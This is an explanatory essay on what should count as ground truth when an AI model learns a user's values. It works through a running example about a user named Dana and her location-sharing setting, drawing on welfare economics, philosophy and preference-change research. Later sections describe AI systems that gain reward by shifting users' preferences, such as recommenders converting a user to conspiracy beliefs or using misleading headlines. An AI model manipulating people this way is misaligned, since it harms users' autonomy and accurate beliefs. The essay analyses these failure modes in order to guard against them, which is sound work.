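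A simplified example with invented figures shows how an anchor works. Suppose users value half of their notifications, never press "See less often" on those, and press it on 2% of all notifications. They must then press it on 4% of the notifications they don't value. Now suppose they press it on 2.4% of the notifications they click. If clicking doesn't affect how readily people press the button on something they don't value, then 60% of the clicked notifications (2.4 divided by 4) were unwanted, compared with 50% of all notifications. A click would therefore be a sign that the user did not value the notification.

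But people often click on a notification to find out what it is, and only then decide that they don't want it. Suppose they press the button on 8% of the unwanted notifications they have clicked. Then only 30% of the clicked notifications (2.4 divided by 8) were unwanted, and a click is a good sign that the user wanted the notification. The record of behaviour is the same in both cases, but the conclusions differ because the builder assumes a different link between clicking and pressing the button.

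The researchers met this problem when they fitted their model to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. They tried three versions. The first treated all behaviours as independent once it was known whether the user valued the notification. The second allowed for some links between behaviours, and the full version also included the link from clicking or opening a notification to pressing "See less often". The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. Before any behaviour was observed, the probability was 0.50.

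| Behaviour | Independent signals | Without the link to "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The zeros are negative results that the researchers set to zero, since a probability can't be negative. They suggest that the independence assumption was wrong. In the middle version, even watching a video seemed to show that the user didn't value the notification. Only the full model gave results that the researchers found reasonable.

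That is fairly weak evidence that the full model is right, because Milli, Belli and Hardt added the missing link after seeing that the earlier results looked wrong. They suggest also checking such a model against surveys of what users value, but they didn't do this. The later audit of Twitter is a reason to run that check. If people often reply to political tweets out of anger, a reply to one may be much weaker evidence of value than the figure of 0.93 implies.

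The method needed assumptions beyond the anchor. To estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value, the researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that users valued none of them. They also assumed that users valued half of the notifications the algorithm had chosen. They call this approach a rough heuristic that needs care.

More data would make the estimates more precise but couldn't prove that "See less often" means what the researchers assumed. They had to argue for that meaning from the button's wording and how people use it. They argued similarly against using the "favourite" button as an anchor, because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

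Dana's builder would have to make an argument of this kind too. Dana might tell the assistant after an evening of sharing not to let it happen again, but that wouldn't by itself show that she never valued the evening. She could say it after a quarrel with a friend and take it back a week later. Anchoring on her considered ranking would avoid that problem, but it would also change what the model measures. "Value" means something like what Dana is glad of afterwards if the anchor is regret, and what she accepts as her own if it is endorsement. More records of her evenings can't show which meaning her assistant should use.

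## Which test should count as ground truth

To decide what the model should aim at, Dana's builder needs an argument about what makes something good for her. Economists have debated this when judging whether a policy leaves someone better off, and philosophers have debated it when asking what a person's good consists of. They have defended choice, experience, informed desire and endorsement as the standard, and these can lead to different decisions about her location setting.

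### What she chooses

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer defended choice against colleagues who wanted to use brain scans and happiness ratings. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a blog post that quotes their essay at length, discusses two of their arguments. One is that a theory inspired by psychology adds nothing unless it predicts new choices, in which case economists can test it against choices. The other is that an economist who adopts a different measure of welfare is engaging in what Gul and Pesendorfer call "social activism", by recommending that people change their preferences or that someone in authority intervene.

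By this standard, an assistant should usually share Dana's location, because that is what she usually does. Her regrets matter only if they help predict what she will do next.

Noahpinion objects that the same choices can have two possible explanations, which other evidence could help distinguish. Share prices alone can't show whether investors' tolerance for risk has changed or their expectations are mistaken, but a survey of their expectations might. Similarly, Dana's seven evenings could reflect either a low concern for privacy or a belief that only her friends can see her. If the builder asks what she believes, they can better predict what she will do when she learns that the app sells her data. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept using a survey this way, because its purpose would be to predict choices.

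Noahpinion's reply to the charge of activism is a stronger objection to using choices as ground truth. Deciding to treat a record of choices as a measure of welfare is as much a moral judgement as deciding to use happiness would be.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives three reasons someone might make that judgement in favour of choice. Choices may be a good proxy for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect for its own sake. The second reason applies well to assistants, since a company that earns money when Dana shares has a motive to conclude that she really wants to. But it supports letting Dana choose. If an assistant predicts that she will share and turns the setting on before she picks up her phone, it hasn't deferred to any choice she made that evening.

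Bernheim also shows that choices can be useless as a proxy for well-being. In his example, a man splits a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it, though he might have been happier if someone else had given him all of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Dana gets 2 points of enjoyment from an evening of sharing and 5 from a private one, but guilt takes away 10 points if she turns her friends down. Sharing leaves her with 2 points and refusing leaves her with −5, so she shares every time. If the app broke down and nobody could share, she would get the full 5 points from a private evening because she would feel no guilt. Nobody could learn this from a record of her choices. Even offering to turn the setting off for her wouldn't help, because accepting the offer would also mean turning her friends down.

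### Which of her choices to count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid this problem by defining welfare by what a person chooses, whether or not her choices reflect some deeper objective. Their basic rule is that x is better than y for someone if she never chooses y when x is available. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the time of the choice or which option is the default, which may influence a choice but shouldn't matter to someone acting on the chooser's behalf. Dana sometimes shares and sometimes doesn't, so neither setting is better by this rule, and the assistant gets no guidance.

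Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, as participants did in the most divisive kidney comparison, would make the same choice ten times in a row only about 22% of the time.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options, for example because she overlooked something or wrongly predicted the consequences. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors are willing to be hit. Evidence of such a mistake can come from a test of what the person knew or from her statement that she misunderstood.

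Regret then helps decide which choices count. The builder can discard a choice Dana regrets because she wrongly thought only her friends could see her, but should keep one she regrets because of a quarrel. If the false belief explains all four of her regretted evenings and none of the others, three evenings of sharing and three private ones remain, which still give no guidance. If she held the false belief on all seven evenings when she shared, only the private ones remain, and privacy is better for her by Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

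The method works less well for temptation. Suppose Dana knows all the facts, but wants privacy at noon and shares at nine. Someone could trust her noon choice because she made it away from the temptation, or her nine o'clock choice because only then does she feel how much she wants company. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle this. Asking Dana which should count doesn't help either. If she answers at noon, her answer is one more choice made away from the temptation. The builder would need a further choice to show that this one deserves special authority, and Bernheim and Rangel see no logical place to stop.

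Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that every judgement about welfare needs some assumption about how choices relate to what people want. With suitable assumptions, they think choices can reveal both a person's preferences and some of her mistakes. For instance, the builder could offer Dana $10 if the app turns out to sell location data, or $10 if a die lands on six. If she picks the die, she presumably thinks the chance of a sale is below one in six. If the app sells the data, the builder has found a false belief and can work out what she would have chosen without it. This requires only the safe assumption that Dana would like a better chance of winning $10. There is no equally safe assumption about whether she sees her interests more clearly at noon or at nine.

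### How her life feels

In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad it feels. They proposed measuring an episode by adding up how the person feels from moment to moment. If u(t) is the quality of her experience at time t, the total is

total experienced utility = ∫ u(t) dt

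Suppose Dana shares her location and spends three hours with friends at +4 an hour. Then an acquaintance she has been avoiding finds her, and the last hour is worth −6. The evening totals 6. Four hours at home at +1 an hour would have totalled 4, so by this standard she was right to share.

She may still regret it on Saturday, because people give extra weight to the most intense moments and the end when they remember an experience. In one trial, Kahneman and other colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin would therefore trust a record of Dana's feelings through the evening over her memory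 of it.

The experience standard has a serious weakness on privacy. If a company keeps a file on Dana's movements for ten years and she never finds out, no moment of her life feels any worse. By this standard she has lost nothing, though she may object precisely to being tracked in secret. People also care about things besides their own feelings, like the students who would give up some happiness for a practical career.

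Dana's feelings can't reflect a file nobody tells her about, even if, as a defender could reply, what people care about usually affects how they feel in the end. *Utility and Happiness* gives feelings a smaller role. It proposes that happiness is the sum of a short-lived elation, which depends on recent news about how well one's life is going, and a baseline mood, which is one good among others, like health. If so, Dana's dismay when she learns about the data sales is good evidence that she cares about her privacy. Its disappearance a week later isn't evidence that she has stopped caring, because the news is old by then.

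### What she would want if she knew more

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and reasoning without error. He described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A Lonnie who understood his condition would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

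Railton's wording matters because the informed person and the actual one need different things. An informed Dana doesn't want to read the app's privacy policy, because she already knows what is in it, but she would want the actual Dana to read it.

David Lewis proposed a related account in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He held that valuing something means wanting to want it, and that something is a value if we would value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Dana would have to vividly imagine what it would be like for a stranger to buy her location history, not just know that it could happen. She would also have to imagine what it would be like to miss her friends for months.

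If Dana would refuse to share once she knew about the data sales, this standard favours privacy, even if she has shared every evening so far. Bernheim and Rangel could not draw that conclusion from her past choices, because they need at least some choices she made while properly understanding her options.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) criticized the idea of a fully informed self. To compare all the lives Dana could lead, this self would have to know each one from the inside. But part of the experience of living in a village without phones is never having known anything else, and someone who remembers other lives can't have that experience. Sobel considered letting the informed self forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he saw no reason to expect a sensible verdict from someone in that state. Rosati added that what a person makes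 of information depends on her character. A self who could take in every possible life would have to differ so much from Dana that it isn't clear why Dana should accept its advice.

These objections are strong against a complete theory of a person's good, but an assistant rarely needs one. On Friday, the relevant facts are who gets the location data, what has happened to other people who shared theirs, and whether Dana's friends could find her some other way. Dana could learn all this in ten minutes without becoming a different person. The assistant can give her these facts and then ask what she wants, so the builder doesn't have to guess what an informed Dana would choose.

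Even then, someone has to select the facts, and an assistant that described three cases of stalking and none of loneliness would push her towards privacy. Reading about something also gives a person much less than what Lewis calls imaginative acquaintance. That may be one reason explaining the trade-offs to the students in the wallet study didn't bring their choices closer to what they said about privacy.

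### What she accepts as her own

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is about desires about other desires. Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wants to act on a different desire. When the addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire that is his in one sense, but he feels that it moves him against his will. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

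Dana may be a little like the unwilling addict. At nine she wants to share, but she also wants to be someone who sticks to her wish for privacy on a Friday night. If her endorsement is the standard, the assistant should keep her location private, and her frequent sharing shows only how strong her desire to share is.

Gary Watson asked in 1975 why the higher desire should have this authority. It is one more desire, and Dana could have a third about whether to be moved by the second. If each desire needs approval from a higher one, the approvals never end. If they stop somewhere, the last desire is itself unapproved, and it is hard to see why it should represent her values when the first one didn't. Bernheim and Rangel's difficulty with choices between choices has the same structure.

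Frankfurt originally answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that questions about higher-order desires no longer arise. In a later essay, he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column twice and gets the same answer could check it again, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that another check would give the same result. This is a good answer to the charge that stopping is arbitrary, and it gives the builder another reason to ask Dana for her ranking again after a few weeks.

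Interviewing someone repeatedly about her values won't reveal an error that she makes every time. Dana might put privacy first in every interview because her family taught her that enjoying attention is vain. Her endorsement would be stable and decisive, but she might be better off without that ranking. A defender of endorsement could say that she should reflect on where the ranking came from. That seems right, but it relies on a standard of good reflection that her endorsement doesn't supply.

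### Whether a settled preference lies underneath

Builders who correct Dana's choices for ignorance or haste usually assume that removing the errors will leave a consistent set of preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists have no good grounds for this assumption. They say it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent would form its preferences.

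In one experiment, some students could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and could then sell it. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who could sell it. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

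Another of their examples resembles Dana's choices at noon and at nine. Workers chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon which free snack they would receive a week later. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. The workers knew the snacks and knew how hungry they got each day, so better information would not have removed the difference.

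Infante and colleagues use an imagined cafeteria customer, Joe, to show that removing errors might not help. Joe takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is nearer the front. They then give him perfect attention, memory, information and self-control, so he knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health. Suppose these facts still don't determine which is better for him overall. He will feel the same pull towards whatever is at the front, and he can follow it without making a mistake in reasoning, so his choice can still depend on the display.

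Paul Slovic similarly concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the method of asking helps shape it. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found in experiments that many people prefer a bet with a good chance of a modest prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, yet ask a higher price when selling the second bet. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize. If people looked up a stored preference, their choices and prices should rank the bets in the same order. A builder who asks Dana what price she would accept for her location data might therefore find a different trade-off from one who asks her to choose between two settings.

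Correcting inconsistent answers can therefore remove something the person meant. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for doctors who must treat an unconscious patient and have only her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctors would estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, remove these distortions, and choose the treatment that fits the corrected answers. An assistant that acts while Dana is asleep could do the same. But the correction assumes that the patient's real preferences obey expected utility theory, including its independence axiom. In the revision experiments, many people kept choices that broke that axiom after seeing the conflict.

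Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices and a customer picks the more expensive tariff, we can reasonably assume that she wanted to pay less. Dana may have preferences this clear, such as not wanting strangers to know where she sleeps. But she may still not have a settled rate at which she would trade privacy for an evening with friends.

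An opposing view is that people can have false beliefs about their own values. Someone may say that she thought she wanted to be a lawyer until she tried it, or that an ambition turned out to be her parents'. She is describing a discovery about herself as well as a change in what she feels like doing. On this view, pleasure and disgust are evidence about a person's values, and she can discount that evidence when something else explains the feeling. If Dana feels uneasy about Friday and then remembers that she just read an alarming article about phone tracking, she may reasonably decide that her unease is weak evidence of how much privacy matters to her.

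This view accounts for why people treat some of their past desires as errors, which is hard to explain if preferences exist only once someone asks about them. But saying that Dana is learning about her values implies that there are facts about them to learn, and that her beliefs will tend to get closer to those facts. The way people talk can't establish this, since they might say they discovered a value when they actually invented it.

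An experiment could provide some evidence about whether users' values depend on where their reflection starts. Suppose one group starts by thinking about the harms of tracking and another by thinking about friendship, and the share who put privacy first is 30 percentage points higher in the first group. Both groups then consider the same facts and cases for several weeks. If the gap shrinks to 3 points, the users were probably converging on something that didn't depend on where they began. If it stays near 30, the starting point helped shape their values. The results might well differ between values.

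A builder doesn't have to wait for such an experiment. The model's prediction for Dana changes at a privacy weight of about 0.35. If different ways of asking put her weight anywhere from 0.45 to 0.60, the prediction is the same every time, and whether an exact weight exists doesn't matter in practice. If they put it anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50, the predicted setting depends on how she was asked. The assistant should then leave the decision to Dana, because there may be no exact weight to measure.

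### Why being glad afterwards may prove little

Suppose Dana is deciding whether to quit her job and broadcast her daily life to an audience. She expects that after five years she would love the work, have made friends through it, and be glad she did it. This sounds like a good reason to go ahead.

Elizabeth Harman (2009) examined this pattern of thought in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*. One of her cases is a teenager who is thinking of having a baby. If she has it, she will love the child and won't wish that she had waited. Her later attitude will be reasonable, because people have good reason to be glad that those they love exist. But it doesn't show that having a baby at that age was the better choice, because her gladness comes from an attachment that the choice created.

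The same problem affects Dana's plan. If she keeps her job, she may be just as glad after five years that her life stayed private. Suppose 90% of people who start broadcasting are later glad they did, and 90% of people who decide against it are glad of that. Dana is then very likely to be glad of either choice, so she can't use that to decide between them. A builder who surveyed only the broadcasters would see 90% satisfaction and might recommend broadcasting to everyone.

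Some later gladness still supports the earlier choice. Dana might leave a party early and later be glad because she slept well, which she already wanted to do. Gladness doesn't support the earlier choice when it rests on a new attachment or new values. The builder can ask Dana what she is glad about and whether it mattered to her beforehand.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a further problem for decisions like this one. Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have known without having them, and some also change what she cares about. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Her friends who have already done it say they love it, and that a human can't understand what it is like. She can't picture the life well enough to judge it by her present values, and if she accepts, she will judge it by different ones. Paul thinks having a child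 is often like this.

Dana could find out how the decision worked out for people similar to her, but Paul worries that such figures measure those people's satisfaction by the values they ended up with and don't show Dana what the life would be like for her. Paul suggests that a person can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. An assistant could ask Dana whether she wants that, but it couldn't infer the answer from her earlier decisions or settle the question by predicting her satisfaction.

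Having her location on for one Friday evening is very unlikely to change Dana's values, so her regret on Saturday is much better evidence of her earlier values than gladness five years after a major life change would be.

### Letting the standard depend on the decision

AI companies have to give their systems some standard. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, approves of a user relying on the model in ways she would endorse on reflection, and gives weight to her long-term well-being. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, directs its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. The phrase "on reflection" rules out treating every click as a statement of the user's values, but it doesn't specify which facts she should reflect on, for how long, or which of her judgments to trust if they differ by time of day.

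One way to make the standard more specific is to vary it with what the assistant is doing.

| What the assistant is doing | Proposed standard | What it would do for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a routine task | What she usually chooses | Share on the kinds of evening when she normally does |
| Giving advice | What she would want if she knew the facts | Tell her about the data sales before recommending a setting |
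| Taking an action that is hard to reverse | What she explicitly endorses | Ask before uploading several years of location history |

This is close to how people treat a human assistant. Someone who always orders the same lunch doesn't want to discuss her values each day, but she would be angry if her assistant sold her house because of a prediction about what she wanted.

Dana's record is a problem for the first row. Setting her location is a very routine task, yet she regrets sharing it on more than half of the evenings when she does. Repeating a choice often makes it easy to predict, but doesn't make it a good standard. The row is easier to defend if the assistant copies only the routine choices she rarely regrets.

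Small actions can also add up to a large one. A stranger can learn little from Dana's location on one evening, but 200 evenings may reveal where she lives, whom she sees and when she is away. If the app sells each evening's data, she can't get any of it back. An assistant that classified each evening separately would never reach the third row, where the total effect belongs. The assistant has to classify the whole series of actions it expects to take.

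The table also combines what counts as an error with how sure the assistant must be before it risks one. A builder should keep these questions separate. Suppose Dana loses 0.2 points from an interruption, 1 point from a wrong setting that she can easily undo, and 50 points from an irreversible mistake. If the assistant is 85% sure of its prediction, changing the reversible setting has an expected loss of 0.15 points, so it should act without asking. The irreversible action has an expected loss of 7.5 points, so it should ask first. It would have to be more than 99.6% sure to take that action without asking. The standard of error is the same in both cases, but the larger possible loss requires more confidence.

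Much of the proposal's appeal therefore comes from how harmful mistakes can be, and doesn't require Dana's values to mean one thing on a routine evening and another when she sells her house. But the calculation can't determine what counts as a mistake. The assistant might be 90% sure about Friday if a mistake is a departure from Dana's usual choice, but only 30% sure if it is a departure from what she endorses.

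How much the builder can learn from each test depends on the decision. Dana makes routine choices often and has changed little by the time she looks back on them, so both her choices and her regrets are informative. She may decide to move abroad only once. There are no earlier choices to predict that decision from, and if she is glad of it later, her gladness may come from the life the move created. The builder has to rely much more on what she says beforehand, after she has learned the relevant facts. This is a better reason than convenience for giving her explicit endorsement more weight in large decisions.

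For Friday evening, the assistant can often avoid deciding whether the noon or the nine o'clock Dana is the real one. It can tell her what the app does with her data, ask at noon which setting she wants as the default, and let her change it with one tap at nine. Some default has to apply, and she has a better claim to set it than the company does, even though Bernheim and Rangel are right that her noon answer has no special authority as a choice about her choices. If she has no clear preference, the assistant should leave sharing off, because she can turn it on at nine but can't take back location data the app has already sold.

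## When the assistant changes the values it is tested against

Suppose that in January Dana puts privacy first, with weights of 0.5 for privacy, 0.3 for pleasure and 0.2 for security, and acts on them. Her new assistant has the weights for privacy and pleasure swapped, so it predicts a 0.62 probability that she will share her location on a given evening, when the true figure is 0.15. It turns sharing on by default, and at first she usually turns it off. But her friends start using the app to find her instead of phoning, and she gets used to it. By July she shares on 62% of evenings, doesn't regret it, and says pleasure comes first.

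The model now passes all three tests, although nobody has corrected it. Its accuracy has risen from 15% to 62%, and its log loss has fallen from about 0.9 (worse than guessing) to 0.66 (slightly better). The scores improved because Dana changed to fit the model, but a builder who saw only the scores would think the model had learned about her. Dana may be better off for the change, since she may have discovered that she likes being easy to find, but the July tests can't show whether she did.

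### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume something about how their values lead to those choices. If the assumption is wrong, a builder can change either the assumption or the way people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the way people choose.

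Participants compared pairs of short routes in a version of Knox and colleagues' earlier van task. The researchers tried to make some participants choose by the score so far and others by technical regret.

In one experiment, the screen showed each route's score or regret, but nobody told participants to use it. In others, the researchers trained participants to calculate either figure and choose by it, then tested them on the same task or a new one. The last method changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often each rule predicted people's choices, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

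| Method | People per group | Score so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure shown on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Changing one sentence made people's choices fit the score rule about 10 points better. The regret question had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to choose the way it encouraged. The significance tests treat hundreds of answers from nine or ten people as independent evidence, so the smaller differences are less certain than the tests suggest. In another experiment, where tunnels moved the van to random places, a question written to encourage one rule significantly shifted people towards a different rule.

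Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that such methods improve the data. The methods are meant to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves, so that the algorithm interprets the answers correctly. The researchers could check whether the data improved because they had taught participants what everything was worth. In most of the experiments, an algorithm that learned from the influenced choices more often recovered rewards that led to near-optimal driving. The exception was training people to use the score so far in the original task. Those people's choices fitted the rule much better, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from the control group's choices. The researchers trace this at least partly to a lack of comparisons in which only one route had reached the goal, and adding 50 artificial ones helped.

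A better fit is much weaker evidence that people accept the rule. After training on the original task, the score rule and the regret rule each predicted about 75% of the choices in their group. Participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.2 for the score rule and 6.3 for the regret rule. In the new task, the score rule predicted 86.3% of choices, with an average agreement of 4.8, while the regret rule predicted 72.6%, with an average of 6.6. The score rule fitted better even though people agreed with it less, because they were following instructions.

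Nobody has taught Dana what her privacy is worth, so the app's builder can't check the learned weights against the right ones. If the app asked her which evening had the better immediate outcome, she would probably think about the fun she had rather than a harm that might come years later. Her answers would then fit a pleasure-first model better, even if her values hadn't changed. A builder who rewords a question should not count a higher score as progress until the model also does better on choices Dana makes without seeing the new wording.

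### How choosing can change what people like

An assistant might influence Dana just by having her choose. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reports that people in such experiments usually rate the item they chose higher than before and the item they rejected lower. The traditional explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about rejecting something they liked, and adjust their preferences to match the choice.

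In 2010 Chen and Risen objected that these results could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Dana's true liking is 7.4 for one café and 6.6 for another, but her ratings vary from day to day, and today she gives both a 7. She will probably choose the first café, which she likes more. If she does, her later ratings will average 7.4 and 6.6, so the chosen café will seem to have gained 0.4 points and the rejected one to have lost 0.4. If she picks the first café 80% of the time, the chosen café will later be rated 0.48 points higher on average (0.8 × 0.8 minus 0.2 × 0.8), although her liking for both has stayed the same.

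Izuma and Murayama simulated people whose true preferences never changed, and their ratings of the chosen and rejected options still moved apart after a choice. The ratings moved furthest after difficult choices, which is also what the traditional explanation predicts, so finding that pattern in real people doesn't show that choosing changed their preferences.

Better designs separate the two effects. Researchers can arrange the choice so that it can't reflect what people like, for example by hiding which option is which. They can also have a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. Any gap between the chosen and rejected items in that group must come from noise, because the choice hadn't happened yet. If the gap were 0.48 points in the comparison group and 0.70 in people who chose after the first rating but before the second, choosing would account for about 0.22. Izuma and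 Murayama say some studies with improved designs have found real changes, though they don't find all of this evidence compelling. According to *Constructive Alignment*, the later research shows that choices change preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Dana's preferences could well be weak or uncertain when a decision about sharing is close.

It is also unclear how long such changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments that used Brehm's method. In one, changes in people's ratings of books stayed the same for up to 30 minutes. In the other, people who had chosen between jobs rated the rejected job higher after four minutes and the chosen one higher after 15, but showed no change after 90. We can infer little from either result about the effects of six months of daily use.

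Repeated choices could have a stronger effect than a single one. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people may learn their own preferences the way they learn other people's, by observing behaviour and then explaining it. If so, when Dana looks back on a spring when she shared most evenings, she may conclude that she likes to share, even though the assistant turned the setting on.

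### Scoring by the first Dana or the last

If Dana's preferences change, someone has to decide which preferences the assistant should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal way to compare the options. In the standard model of sequential decisions, an action in one situation leads to a new situation, and one fixed reward function scores the result. The paper adds a variable θ for everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ as well as the situation, and the same event can score differently under different values of θ.

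Over H steps, numbered from 0, the assistant could then maximise any of these totals:

initial preferences: Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

current preferences: Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

final preferences: Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

The first total rates every step by what the person wanted at the start, the second by what she wanted at that step, and the third by what she wants at the end.

Suppose Dana's assistant has to pick one location setting and keep it for two months. When Dana puts privacy first, she gives 2 points a month to "off", 1 to "friends" and −6 to "everyone". When she puts pleasure first, she gives 4 to "friends" and 6 to "everyone". She starts out putting privacy first, but a month of sharing her location with friends or everyone makes her put pleasure first.

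| Setting | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Friends | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Everyone | −6 − 6 = −12 | −6 + 6 = 0 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The best setting is "off" by Dana's initial preferences, "friends" by current preferences and "everyone" by final preferences, though Dana would have hated "everyone" in the first month. A builder who runs all three tests only in July is scoring by final preferences, because Dana is using July's preferences to make the choices, look back on them and judge the profile.

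Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already make an implicit choice about which preferences to score by. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble scoring by current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished answers is closer to using final preferences. In both cases the system can gain by changing the person. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but once he believes in conspiracies he rates each further one at +100, so by the third video his ratings total +100 and the system has gained by converting him.

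Planning less far ahead would prevent that strategy but wouldn't remove every reason to influence people. A system that plans only for the next click may still show misleading headlines, because the trust it will lose later doesn't affect its choice.

Scoring by initial preferences can trap people, even though it looks safer. If Bob believed in conspiracies at the time the system learned his preferences, the system would try to convert him back when he later lost interest. Updating the model regularly might not help, because if the system has kept Bob interested, he will say he wants to stay that way. Scoring by initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would come to dislike that life if he lived it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would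 push him into that life and keep him there.

The paper compares eight standards and finds that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is often too cautious to be useful. One cautious standard allows a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Dana's assistant would have to leave sharing off, because a Dana who put privacy first would give "friends" 2 points over the two months and "off" 4. The examples are invented, and the system in them knows exactly how people will change. They show that each standard can fail, but not how often real assistants influence people this way.

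### Limiting how far an assistant may push

Constructive Alignment accepts that assistants will influence people and proposes five constraints on how they do so. An assistant should avoid setting a user's short-term wants against her deeper values, limit how far it shifts her preferences, and avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. She should also endorse the outcome when she looks back.

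The limit on influence restricts how far the person's expected preferences may differ from those she would have had under some baseline, such as not using the assistant. Suppose Dana's privacy weight would stay at 0.50 without the assistant but falls by 0.03 a month with it. After six months it is 0.32, and the monthly gaps, which grow from 0.03 to 0.18, add up to 0.63. If the builder allows a gap of up to 0.20 in any month and a total of up to 0.70, the assistant stays within both limits. But Dana's weight has fallen below 0.35, where the model's prediction changes from private to sharing, so the limits can allow a change in what she chooses.

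The endorsement constraint has the same weakness as the July tests, because it uses the person's final preferences. An assistant that changed Dana's preferences enough would satisfy it. The constraint on beliefs doesn't fully solve this problem. If Dana wrongly thinks that only her friends can see her location, an assistant that never mentions the data sales still satisfies the constraint, because it hasn't made her belief any less accurate.

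The paper, prepared for a January 2026 workshop, contains no experiments or simulations. It leaves open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. The baseline matters a great deal because a tutor should change a student's values more than a calendar app should. For an educational assistant, the paper suggests a comparison with a human tutor instead of with no help.

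### Four safeguards

Before Dana starts using the assistant, the builder can record her ranking, her reasons for it and her decisions in some concrete cases. The record can show that she has changed, but not why. Scoring the model against this record as the correct answer would also risk holding her to a view she has good reason to abandon.

A comparison group can show how much of the change comes from the assistant. Suppose 200 people put privacy first in January, and the builder gives the assistant to a random half of them. By July, 40 of the 100 people with the assistant put pleasure first, compared with 15 of the 100 without it. The assistant therefore changed the ranking of about 25 people. If Dana is one of the 40, and the assistant never pushes anyone the other way, there is about a 63% chance (25 divided by 40) that she would still have put privacy first without it. The comparison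 can't show whether she is one of the 25 or whether the change was good for her. It may understate the effect if people in the two groups are friends, because those with the assistant will expect their friends without it to share too.

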